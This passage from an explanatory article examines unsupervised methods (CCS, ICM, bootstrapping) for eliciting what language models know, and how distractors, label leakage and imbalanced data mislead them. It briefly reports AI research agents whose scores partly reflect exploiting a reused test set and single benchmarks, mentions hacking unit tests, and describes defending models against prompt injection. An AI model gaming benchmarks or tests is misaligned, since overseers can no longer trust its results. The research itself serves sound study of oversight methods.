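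Even when nobody extracts a label, some of the gain from unlimited scoring may be luck, because an agent can train the same method from many random starting points and keep whichever run scores best. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods, not to measure final performance. The 0.97 is therefore less informative than the results on tasks the agents had not used to develop their methods.

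Those results were mixed. After the researchers adjusted its settings but not its design, the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programming. The second method they tried reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on programming, where the student's initial answers were much less reliable.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, produced an improvement of only half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls the method used in this trial the agents' most effective, but the technical report calls it one of the best and gives it a PGR of 0.78 on the chatbot task. The trial therefore probably provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect they extracted the larger model's preferences poorly, and they tried only one simple way of doing so.

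The experiment also showed that a shared score alone did not determine how widely the agents searched. When they all started without a suggested direction, they soon concentrated on a few ideas, such as training a model on its own answers. When each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, they explored more widely and reached a higher PGR, though they were trying to raise the same score. The agents' ideas were not always as new as they looked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an idea called "overlap density" as alien, but *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) had already used that name for a property of data that helps a student outperform its supervisor.

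A later paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), shows how much the choice of test can matter, although it did not use PGR. In one experiment, AI agents tried to make a model resist prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a text to change what the model does. When the agents could see their score on only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap between the model's initial score on it and a perfect one. On a second benchmark for the same problem, the method closed only 2.0 per cent of the gap, and on a third it widened the gap by 11.9 per cent. The researchers usually score agents on three to five benchmarks at once, so that a method has to improve on all of them. This makes it harder to succeed by exploiting the quirks of one benchmark, but it can't correct for a limitation that all the benchmarks share,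 such as containing only questions that somebody has already answered.

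## What have the methods that match gold labels found?

Neither CCS nor ICM has a built-in definition of truth, so the meaning of a high score depends on how the method searches and on what the test's labels record.

### How CCS works

A CCS probe gives two scores to each contrast pair. Call the score for the text ending in "Yes" p⁺ and the score for the text ending in "No" p⁻. Both lie between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

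loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency. If a statement has a 90 per cent chance of being true, its negation should have a 10 per cent chance, so the two scores should add up to 1. A useless probe that gives 0.5 to everything would also meet this condition, so the second term measures confidence by penalising the smaller of the two scores. The second term is not enough by itself either, because a probe could reduce it to zero by giving 0 to everything.

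| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so CCS cannot determine which of its two groups means "yes".

In the 2022 paper on CCS, Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the datasets. For the other five, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment that split the answers evenly between the two options, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on gold labels reached 83.7 per cent. CCS thus closed about a quarter of the gap between asking the models and training on gold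 labels. All of these models are small and old by current standards, and the result mattered mainly because it showed that a search without labels could work at all.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS had found truth or only something that happened to match the labels. They put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most models were unaffected, but one model's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent accuracy, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8. This suggests that CCS can recover something the model's answers don't show. However, the models behaved similarly when the added questions were answered correctly, so the long prefix may have confused this model simply because it was unusual.

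A probe trained on one dataset often worked on others. Training on Amazon product reviews gave an average accuracy of 71.8 per cent on the other tasks, slightly more than training on each task separately did. Burns and colleagues take this as evidence that models have a general representation related to truth. But people could answer the questions in all of these datasets, so a general representation of what an informed person would accept as the right answer should transfer just as well.

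Perhaps the most informative comparison was with an even simpler method, in which Burns and colleagues took the difference between the two activations in each pair and found the direction along which these differences varied most. This method has no consistency or confidence term, but it reached 70.1 per cent, about one point less than CCS. CCS itself could sometimes do well after training on a single pair. Burns and colleagues conclude that truth is often a salient feature, which helps to explain why CCS succeeds without labels. It also means that most of the score could come from the choice of data, because almost any method for finding prominent differences will do well if the most prominent difference between the two texts in a pair is which one is correct. Farquhar and colleagues later proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy CCS's loss equally well.

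### How ICM works

ICM uses a model's predictions instead of its activations. The model is pretrained, which means it has learned to continue text but has had no further training as a chatbot. The prompt contains a claim followed by "I think this Claim is", and the model assigns probabilities to "True" and "False" as the next word. ICM searches for a set of labels that scores well on two criteria.

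One criterion is mutual predictability. ICM hides the label of one claim, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records how probable the model finds the hidden label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities:

P(D) = Σ log P(label of claim i | claim i and all the other labelled claims)

Here D is the whole set of labelled claims. For three claims, the sum is about −0.3 if the model gives each hidden label a probability of 0.9, and about −2.1 if it gives each a probability of 0.5. A sum closer to zero means the labels follow a pattern the model recognises.

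Mutual predictability is not enough, because a set in which every label is "True" is also very predictable. ICM therefore adds logical consistency. I(D) is the number of contradictions between labels. Two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be true, for instance, and neither can "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The overall score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

where α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

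Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

(Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing them without solving the problem.) Statements 1 and 2 contradict each other, as do 3 and 4, so only four of the sixteen possible sets of labels are consistent. A model that has learned the concept of harmlessness will predict matching labels for 2 and 4, which leaves two sets, one with both labeled true and one with both labeled false. The model has also learned what the word "harmless" means, so it gives "true" a higher probability for both. The set with the highest score is therefore false, true, false, true.

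The meaning of the words in the prompt determines which label is which, so ICM, unlike CCS, doesn't need gold labels to decide this. But ICM then searches for the reading of "harmless" or "true" that comes most naturally to a model trained on human writing. If that reading differs from the truth, nothing in U(D) corrects it.

With 1,000 claims there are far too many sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

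1. It gives random labels to a few claims, often eight.
2. It picks another claim, which may be one it has already labelled, and gives it the label the model finds more probable in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it compares the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if U(D) has gone up. If U(D) has gone down, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely the larger the drop and the longer the search has run.

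Suppose ICM has already labelled "5 + 5 = 8" as true and then picks "5 + 5 = 10". In step 3 it can either label the new claim false or relabel the old one as false. If it has also labelled "3 + 4 = 7" as true, relabelling "5 + 5 = 8" gives the more predictable set.

Step 4 resembles simulated annealing, a search technique. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search leave a poor set of labels. With the settings of Wen and colleagues, ICM accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61 per cent of the time at the start, but about 2 per cent after a thousand steps.

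ICM starts with random labels, but it can return to old labels and correct them. So when Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the starting labels wrong in a test with a small model, final accuracy dropped only moderately. After the search, they use the labels as examples in a prompt or to fine-tune the model, and test it on new questions.

### What do ICM's scores measure?

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on school maths (GSM8K) and with the 70-billion-parameter model on the other tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

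| Test | What the gold labels record | CCS | ICM | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Whether a solution to a maths problem is correct | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1, with gold labels |
| TruthfulQA | Whether an answer is true, on topics with common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0, with gold labels |
| Alpaca | Which response most of four people preferred | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5, with one person's label per example |
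| Author gender | The gender each blogger reported | – | 79.7 | 80.5, with gold labels |

On the three tests with verified labels, ICM comes within about one point of a model given the correct labels. Wen and colleagues write that they were at first very sceptical of these results, which seemed too good to be true. They repeated the experiment on several datasets and ran it on a file with the labels removed, and one of them replicated it with different code on a different model.

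ICM's results on GSM8K show that it can pick out something close to mathematical correctness. But the problems are for schoolchildren, so a competent maths teacher's judgments would also match nearly all the labels. We can't tell from ICM's score whether it found correctness or what such a teacher would judge correct.

On TruthfulQA, ICM may have found what well-informed writers say, which on these questions is the same as the truth. The correct answers are well documented, so a careful person with internet access can find most of them. Text from the web very probably contains both the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and articles explaining that it doesn't. TruthfulQA still seems to be a better test because its questions invite popular mistakes, and a method that reported what a believer in those myths would say could not reach ICM's 90.9 per cent.

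Wen and colleagues consider it less worrying that the models might have seen the test during training, because the models did little better than chance when asked directly and because the test presents the questions in a new format. These are reasonable points about memorised test questions, but a model that had never seen TruthfulQA could still have read many articles that debunk the same myths.

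Another problem with the TruthfulQA result is that ICM's consistency check used the gold labels, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues explain in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026). The check required two answers to the same question to get the same label if their gold labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are answers to a question about the biggest city in Europe that does not host the national government. All four have the same gold label, so ICM had to call them all true or all false. If the model recognised that one of them was wrong, the check ensured that the other three were labelled correctly too.

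Running ICM on a file without labels would not have revealed this leak if the file still recorded which answers belonged together. The leak probably explains only part of the score, since Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA was only moderately worse without the consistency check. But it makes the comparison with CCS less fair, because CCS had no such help.

Alpaca is the only one of the four tests on which ICM beat its comparison model. Wen and colleagues describe this as outperforming human supervision, which they find remarkable because helpfulness is hard even for people to judge. However, the test labels are majority votes, while the comparison model learned from labels that each recorded one person's opinion, which is a noisier guide to what most people prefer. The result therefore means that ICM agreed with the majority more often than a model trained on individual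 opinions did.

On the gender task, ICM cannot have been imitating the annotators. Its 79.7 per cent is well above their 60, even allowing for the fact that they judged only 100 test pairs. (Someone who had studied how men and women blog might do better than these annotators, who were simply experienced readers and writers.)

But the model showed much of this ability when asked directly. Wen and colleagues got about 65 per cent this way. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75 per cent, perhaps because they worded the prompt differently. With gold labels they got only about 78 per cent, so an elicitation method could add no more than about three points with their prompt. The model's direct answers were also much better than the annotators' guesses. The task is therefore better evidence that models can outperform people than that ICM uncovers knowledge the models would otherwise not report.

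ICM's mistakes are also informative, though an accuracy score only counts them. Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels that was exactly as accurate as ICM's but had its errors in random places. Prompting the model with ICM's labels worked substantially better. They suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task, which is what an elicitation method should capture. If so, ICM's errors follow a pattern, and it would be worth checking how many are mistakes that people also make.

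### An assistant trained without human preferences

Wen and colleagues also used ICM on a much larger scale, to train a chatbot based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score responses. Wen and colleagues instead used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, using the statement "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B", and trained a reward model on those labels. They trained another reward model on human labels of the same quality as those Anthropic uses for its products. They then used each reward model to train a separate chatbot.

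The original ICM was too slow for this and could not fit such long texts into a prompt. The larger version divides the examples into groups, fine-tunes a model on all but one, and uses that model to relabel the remaining group. It resolves contradictions by keeping the label the model is most confident about.

On average the two assistants scored about the same. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and programming, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were better. The reward models were less evenly matched. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than ICM's. ICM's beat the one trained on only 512 human labels by 6 per cent.

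In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, Wen and colleagues used a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and made a stronger claim for ICM. ICM's reward model was right on 75.0 per cent of a standard test, compared with 72.2 per cent for the one trained on human labels, and its assistant won 60 per cent of direct comparisons with the human-supervised assistant. Both assistants were far behind the Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic released, which was trained for much longer on more data and won 92 per cent of comparisons with the human-supervised assistant. In the later version, which used a stronger model, ICM only roughly matched human supervision, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why.

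In both versions, another of Anthropic's reward models judged the assistants. Wen and colleagues don't describe how this model was trained, but it presumably learned at least partly from human preferences. If so, the experiment shows that a pretrained model already contains much of the information about what people want from a chatbot, and that ICM can bring it out. This is valuable for building assistants, but we learn little from it about questions on which people would prefer a wrong answer.

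### Where gold labels still enter

Choosing a method's settings with gold labels can change its score considerably. Canavan and colleagues decide which end of a probe means "true" by picking the direction with the higher AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so no probe can score below 50 per cent.

Keeping the better of the two readings doesn't change how well a good probe separates the two groups, but it can make a useless probe look slightly informative. Random guesses on Alpaca's 933 test questions would score about 51 per cent on average this way. When Wen and colleagues tested CCS, they also kept the best of all the model's layers, which raises the chance score further. CCS's 53 per cent on Alpaca may therefore be no better than chance.

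The choice of layer can matter more. Wen and colleagues found that CCS's accuracy varied significantly from layer to layer. Burns and colleagues mostly used the last layer but found that the middle layers worked better in two of their models, which they could discover only by scoring the layers against gold labels. Similar choices can sometimes be made without labels. For their models with both an encoder and a decoder, Burns and colleagues decided which one to read mainly by checking which gave the lower loss.

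Prompts raise the same difficulty. In their main results, Burns and colleagues averaged over about nine wordings per dataset, so they did not have to pick the best one. But when they tested how little data CCS needs, they trained it on the wording with which each model's direct answers were most accurate. Shrivastava and colleagues improved accuracy, especially when the prompt contained examples, by removing a space from the end of the prompts used for ICM. Llama models normally attach a space to the beginning of the next word, so after a loose space they tend to predict a number. This problem was visible in the model's predictions, so someone without gold labels could have found it too.

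Researchers also use labels to prepare the data. Burns and colleagues balanced their data so that both answers were equally common. Shrivastava and colleagues used prompts in which half the examples had the label "True", which suits a balanced dataset. The firm with the trading records would not know what share of its trades were illegal, which might be much less than half.

Deciding when to stop may be the hardest choice to make without labels. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code for ICM with settings its developers had confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent before ICM had finished labelling 256 examples. On the gender task, it rose to about 65 per cent, then fell to about 60. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Shrivastava and colleagues could have used gold labels to stop the search at peak accuracy, but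 they considered it unfair to report that figure because a real user would not know when accuracy had peaked.

The word "unsupervised" causes a similar problem in computer vision. *Position* (2026) argues that working with unlabelled images does not mean working without human supervision, and proposes a checklist for papers that claim to be free of such supervision. One item is whether researchers tuned any settings on the data they later used for evaluation. The paper also proposes distinguishing methods that depend on a pretrained model from those that learn directly from the data. By that standard, every method in this section depends on people, since the models learned from human writing and the prompts name human concepts.

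### Simpler methods that come close

Shrivastava and colleagues tried several simpler methods on the same datasets to find out which parts of ICM were responsible for its results. They measured how much each method closed the gap between asking the model directly and giving it gold labels.

The simplest method puts a few examples with random labels into the prompt. This closed between 53 and 93 per cent of the gap, depending on the dataset. The labels contain no information about the right answers, but the examples show the model the kind of question and how to reply. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label scored within one point of several examples with gold labels. Matching gold labels on that dataset is therefore very weak evidence that a method has found the right answers on its own.

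On GSM8K, the content of the labels did matter. The model scored about 61 per cent with random labels and about 68 with gold labels. To close the rest of the gap, Shrivastava and colleagues used bootstrapping, in which the model's answers from one round become the examples for the next. They first asked the model without examples, then put eight of its answers into each new prompt, and finally used the answers from that round in prompts with 128 examples.

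Their best simple method combined bootstrapping with consistency. For each maths problem, it marked as true the solution the model was most confident about and any others that gave the same number, and marked the rest as false. This closed 83 to 100 per cent of the gap with prompts and 91 to 99 per cent with fine-tuning. The method never calculates mutual predictability, although bootstrapping may increase it indirectly. It also needs much less computation than ICM, which took hours on four powerful processors to label 256 examples. Bootstrapping could label 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

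These figures show that the target was easy to reach. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that closing most of the gap on datasets like these is "not a very high bar". The figures don't show that the simple method is better than ICM, because Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results. They had to compare theirs with the published ones, which came from the prompts with the extra space.

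The target also depends on how many gold labels the comparison model gets. The original experiments used about 2,000 training examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, the model trained on gold labels became roughly ten points more accurate, while the simple methods improved less, did not change, or fell to between 50 and 55 per cent. They think that training on so many examples teaches the model something new. If that is right, the larger gap does not mean that the simple methods missed something the model knew. But it also shows that training on gold labels is an unreliable way to measure how much a model knows, since the result changes with the amount of training data.

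Shrivastava and colleagues also built a probe that uses mutual predictability, as ICM does, and compared it with CCS. The two performed about equally well, and often almost as well as a probe trained on gold labels. They considered this unsurprising in hindsight, because both methods look for the dividing line that leaves the widest gap between two groups of examples. Wen and colleagues had presented mutual predictability as a way to avoid the other prominent features that can mislead CCS. The comparison suggests that, at least for probes, mutual predictability may find much the same thing as CCS.

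### Only what is salient

ICM did no better than chance on a task in which the better poem is always the one that mentions the sun. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM cannot elicit a concept or skill that isn't salient to the pretrained model.

The poem task supports this only indirectly, because ICM did not overlook anything the model knew about the experimenters' taste. A more revealing test would use something the model knows but represents only weakly. Still, the task shows how ICM chooses between possible sets of labels. A model can easily tell whether a poem mentions the sun, and labels that followed this rule would probably be very predictable. But the prompt did not steer ICM toward those labels, because it asked which poem was better, and the model's idea of a good poem has little to do with the sun.

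The same dependence could cause trouble when the prompt asks what is true. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect simple methods like theirs to elicit superhuman knowledge from very powerful models, and warn that these methods may fail where "some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong". For example, nearly every doctor might accept a medical theory even though a model trained on patient records could predict recoveries better without it. Labels that follow the theory would be consistent, and the model could easily predict them from one another because it has read many texts that apply the theory. On TruthfulQA, a model can learn the right answers from people who have already corrected the mistake, but nobody has corrected this one. A method that repeated it would therefore score well against gold labels written by doctors.

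## What happens when something is more salient than the truth?

A false theory that nearly every doctor accepts would be a good test of an unsupervised method, but researchers couldn't use it until someone discovered the mistake. They can run an easier test by adding a distractor, a salient feature unrelated to the truth, to questions they can already answer. If a method then sorts the questions by the distractor, its earlier high scores may have depended on truth being the most salient feature in the data.

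Farquhar and colleagues at Google started this line of testing in December 2023. They first proved that the quantity CCS minimises does not single out truth, then looked at what CCS and similar methods learn in practice.

### Any yes-or-no feature satisfies CCS

According to Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem, for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters, there is a probe that reports this feature and has the lowest possible CCS loss.

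The proof is short. Let h be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest, and take the probe that gives the "Yes" text the score p⁺ = h and the "No" text the score p⁻ = 1 − h. The two terms of the loss are then

consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

Since h is either 0 or 1, one of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the confidence term is zero. Neither term can be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss. The probe's overall answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. This equals h, so it indicates whether the number of letters is even, whatever the right answer is.

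A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Suppose a truth probe gives a question's two answers scores of 0.9 and 0.2. Subtracting each from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The scores summed to 1.1 and now sum to 0.9, which is equally far from 1, so the consistency term doesn't change. Farquhar and colleagues correct the original loss so that its confidence term treats scores near 0 and near 1 alike, and with that correction the confidence term doesn't change either. Reversing a probe's answers wherever they disagree with any other chosen feature therefore turns it into a probe that reports that feature, with exactly the same loss.

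The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A real probe takes a weighted sum of activations, and there may be no weighted sum that counts letters. Farquhar and colleagues say that which probe CCS learns depends on factors such as the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and that nobody has a robust argument that these will favour knowledge.

A later experiment helps to explain which features CCS favours. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on a version of Llama 2 using one term of the CCS loss at a time. On five datasets where CCS works well, the confidence term alone gave average accuracies of 81 to 100 per cent, while the consistency term alone gave only 60 to 70. They found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, because the probe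 computes a weighted sum and its outputs can be confident only if that sum takes large values. CCS is therefore biased towards prominent features, even when the experimenter wants a less prominent one.

### Banana or shed

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews, each followed by a sentence that called the review positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. Their main model was the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They tested CCS and the simpler method Burns and colleagues had used, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation. They also tested k-means, which sorts the differences between paired activations into two clusters. They trained each method 50 times from different random starting points.

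The methods identified the reviewers' opinions well without the extra words. With them, accuracy fell to chance, 50 per cent. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the random word instead. CCS gave mixed results, but a substantial number of its probes identified the random word every time. A plot of the activations still showed the reviewers' opinions as a second, less prominent grouping.

The reason for this is not obvious, because both texts in a contrast pair end with the same random word, which should cancel out when a method compares them. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the model also represents combinations of features. Suppose one direction in the activations has the value 1 if the text either calls the review "positive" or ends with "Banana", but not both, and 0 otherwise. The averages that CCS subtracts from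 the "positive" and "negative" texts are then both 0.5.

| Random word | Value for "positive" text | Value for "negative" text | After subtracting the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0 | 1 | −0.5 and +0.5 |
| Shed | 1 | 0 | +0.5 and −0.5 |

The two texts in each pair now have opposite values, and the random word determines which one is positive. A probe that reads this direction is consistent and can be confident, but it classifies the reviews by whether they end with "Banana" or "Shed". Laurito and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models represent such combinations.

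The effect varied by dataset and model. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' datasets, where the task was to choose a text's topic, PCA and k-means still mostly found the right topic. A model further trained to follow instructions was also more resistant, though some of its CCS probes still learned the random word.

### Alice's opinion

Real data seldom contain anything as odd as a stray "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues next tested the methods on the reviews with Alice's random opinions. The prompt introduced her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the reviewer's poorly. The effect was as clear in the model trained to follow instructions only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

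The probes may not have found Alice's beliefs, and Farquhar and colleagues mention a simpler explanation of the results in a footnote. Each text contained two opinion words, one in the statement of Alice's view and one at the end. A probe that only checked whether the two words matched would give exactly the same answers as one that tracked what Alice believed. The experiment shows that the probes did not report the reviewer's opinion, but it does not show that they found a simulated person's beliefs, which are the subject of the argument about human simulators.

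Their third experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the question being asked. The prompt gave three examples of Alice classifying a text by topic. She answered incorrectly whenever the topic was a company, and the prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who wanted to avoid the word "company". The methods then had to classify a new text. When it was about a company, almost half the CCS probes answered as Alice would have, although they did fairly well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

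This is the most interesting of the three results for the argument about simulators, because a probe needs more than word matching to predict an answer that Alice has not yet given. It is also the least secure, since the instruction-tuned model answered accurately with both prompts, and ordinary CCS reached high accuracy when Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other models. They also found that Alice's stated opinions were often a distraction for other models, but less of one than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

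Farquhar and colleagues expect better unsupervised methods to ignore random words. They expect these methods still to confuse a model's knowledge with the beliefs of people it can simulate, because those beliefs are consistent too. They attribute to Burns the reply that only a few features will be consistent in the way knowledge is, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there will be so few. They argue that representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text on the internet.

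*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) is more optimistic about methods that search for coherent answers. It argues that a pretrained model has learned so much that most coherent but false sets of answers, such as conspiracy theories, start with a much lower coherence score than the truth. This is plausible for falsehoods that conflict with most of the training text. The argument is weaker for errors that were common in that text, and for competing answers that are not false but answer a different question, such as whether a statement is left-wing.

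### A harder set of tests

Canavan and colleagues built more realistic tests in February 2026. They argue that the usual benchmarks make elicitation too easy because truth is the most salient feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer the model can give. The firm with the trading records could not assume any of this. Its data might contain features more prominent than legality, most of the trades might be legal, and the law might be unclear in some cases.

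The experiments used Llama 3.1 models that had only been pretrained, mostly the 8-billion-parameter version. The models judged statements without writing out any reasoning first. The experiments tested two groups of methods, one based on prompts and one on probes.

| Method | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Nothing beyond the question |
| Prompting with random labels | Examples whose labels carry no information |
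| Bootstrapped prompting | The model's own answers from earlier rounds |
| CCS and PCA probes | Unlabelled contrast pairs |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Correct labels for statements about which of two numbers is larger |
| Ceilings (a prompt and a probe) | Gold labels for the task itself |

Canavan and colleagues used a probe with random weights as a floor and also tried several ways of combining probes. Apart from the ceilings, no method could use information during training about which distractors were present, how common each answer was or which questions had no answer.

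### Sycophancy, punctuation and tense

The first distractor tests used school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. Canavan and colleagues chose one solution at random and gave it an irrelevant feature. In the sycophancy version, the prompt said that the user wasn't sure, but that a professor had given the answer in the chosen solution. In the other versions, the chosen solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops, or was in the past or future tense instead of the present.

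The professor's opinion reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the extra punctuation, and within 2 with the changed tense. So some distractors make almost no difference to most methods.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is more salient to the model than punctuation, and punctuation more than tense. This would explain the order, but they infer it from the results it is meant to explain. The explanation would be more convincing if a separate measurement, such as how much the activations vary along the direction for each distractor, predicted the loss in accuracy.

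Another possible explanation for some of the lost accuracy is that the unsupervised methods responded sensibly to misleading evidence. In ordinary writing, a professor's answer to a school maths problem is usually right, so it is evidence about the answer, unlike punctuation or tense. In this dataset the professor was right only half the time, but the methods had no labels to learn that from. The same applies to Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert. The failure could still do harm, because the firm's records might include a compliance officer's note that the trades are legal, and the firm would want to know what the model could work out about the trades themselves.

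### When the prompt asks for one thing and the method finds another

Canavan and colleagues had themselves added the distractors to the maths problems, but two other datasets already contained competing features. One of these, LIAR, consists of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated in the version that Canavan and colleagues used. They could therefore ask about either property and see which set of labels the answers matched better.

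On prompts about whether a statement was left-wing, every method matched political leaning better than correctness, as it should. On prompts about whether the statement was factually correct, every method except combinations of many PCA probes still matched political leaning better. Even the easy-to-hard probe failed, although it was trained on correct labels for comparisons between numbers.

The other dataset, Civil Comments, contains news-site comments labeled for several kinds of incivility. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception this time, and the PCA combinations failed like the other methods.

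Part of the problem with the political statements could be that a model with 8 billion parameters doesn't know whether many of them are true, and a method cannot elicit knowledge the model doesn't have. But ignorance alone would not produce answers that track political leaning when the prompt is about something else. Even if ignorance is part of the cause, the result may be just as bad in practice, because a user who saw confident answers to a factual question would have no reason to suspect that they reflected political leaning.

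These results are also a problem for ICM, which relies on the prompt's wording to determine what its labels mean. Bootstrapped prompting relies on the prompt in the same way, but its answers on LIAR still followed political leaning.

### Rare cases and questions without answers

CCS should have trouble when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose every maths solution in the training data is wrong. Every text that says "Yes, this is correct" is then false, and every text that says "No" is true. CCS subtracts each group's average to remove the difference between the words, so it should also remove the difference between true and false.

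The experiments only partly supported this argument. When all the training solutions were wrong, CCS and PCA probes did about as well as they did with balanced data, or better, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. When all the solutions were right, both did significantly worse. The argument applies equally to both cases, so something else must explain the difference.

A more realistic test used command sequences labelled safe or malicious, with training sets in which 50, 99 or 100 per cent of the sequences were safe. Canavan and colleagues used AUROC, on which guessing gives 0.5, to measure how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. It doesn't use this training data, so the lack of malicious examples could not affect it. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter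 Llama but only 0.67 with the smaller model, although CCS had reached 0.75 with balanced data.

In a post about the research, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues write that scores on the command sequences were low even when the data were balanced, which they attribute partly to salient features such as length. The firm might well face both imbalanced data and misleading salient features. If it tried to correct the imbalance by first sorting its trades with a rough classifier, an idea Canavan and colleagues mention, a salient feature could mislead that classifier too.

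The last test mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and intermediate scores to the political claims. Canavan and colleagues measure this with relative confidence, the share of the total variation in the scores that comes from differences among the maths solutions. If G is the set of scores for the maths solutions, P the set for the political claims, and μ a set's average, then

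relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

Var is the variance, which measures how widely the scores are spread. Suppose a method gives +1 to every correct solution and −1 to every incorrect one, and the two are equally common. The method's relative confidence then depends on how it scores the political claims.

| Scores for the political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
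| All 0 | 100% |
| Half +1 and half −1 | 50% |
| All +1 | 67% |

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60 per cent, even though some were good at distinguishing correct from incorrect maths solutions. CCS mainly separated the maths from the politics, because that was the most obvious difference between the examples. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

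They concede that mixing school maths with political claims is unrealistic, and that the sharp contrast between the two caused some of the failures. The result for bootstrapped prompting is harder to dismiss. Its answers on the political claims were consistent and followed a pattern the model could easily predict, which is what a search for coherence rewards. Only someone who already knew that these questions had no factual answer could tell that something had gone wrong.

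### Can several methods together do better?

Canavan and colleagues tested two ways of improving the probes. The first was to combine many probes, in the hope that truth would be among the features the probes had found, even if it was not the most salient. They used either 128 or 256 probes, which either had random weights or came from PCA. In the purely unsupervised version, they added the probes one at a time and reversed any probe that disagreed with the others on at least half the examples, so that the probes would not cancel each other out.

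The second was to use easy labels to choose between features that an unsupervised method had found. Canavan and colleagues scored every probe on the number comparisons and gave more weight to those that did better. If one probe ranked true statements above false ones 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, the first received about 20 times as much weight. In a variant, they trained a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions and on correct labels for the easy ones.

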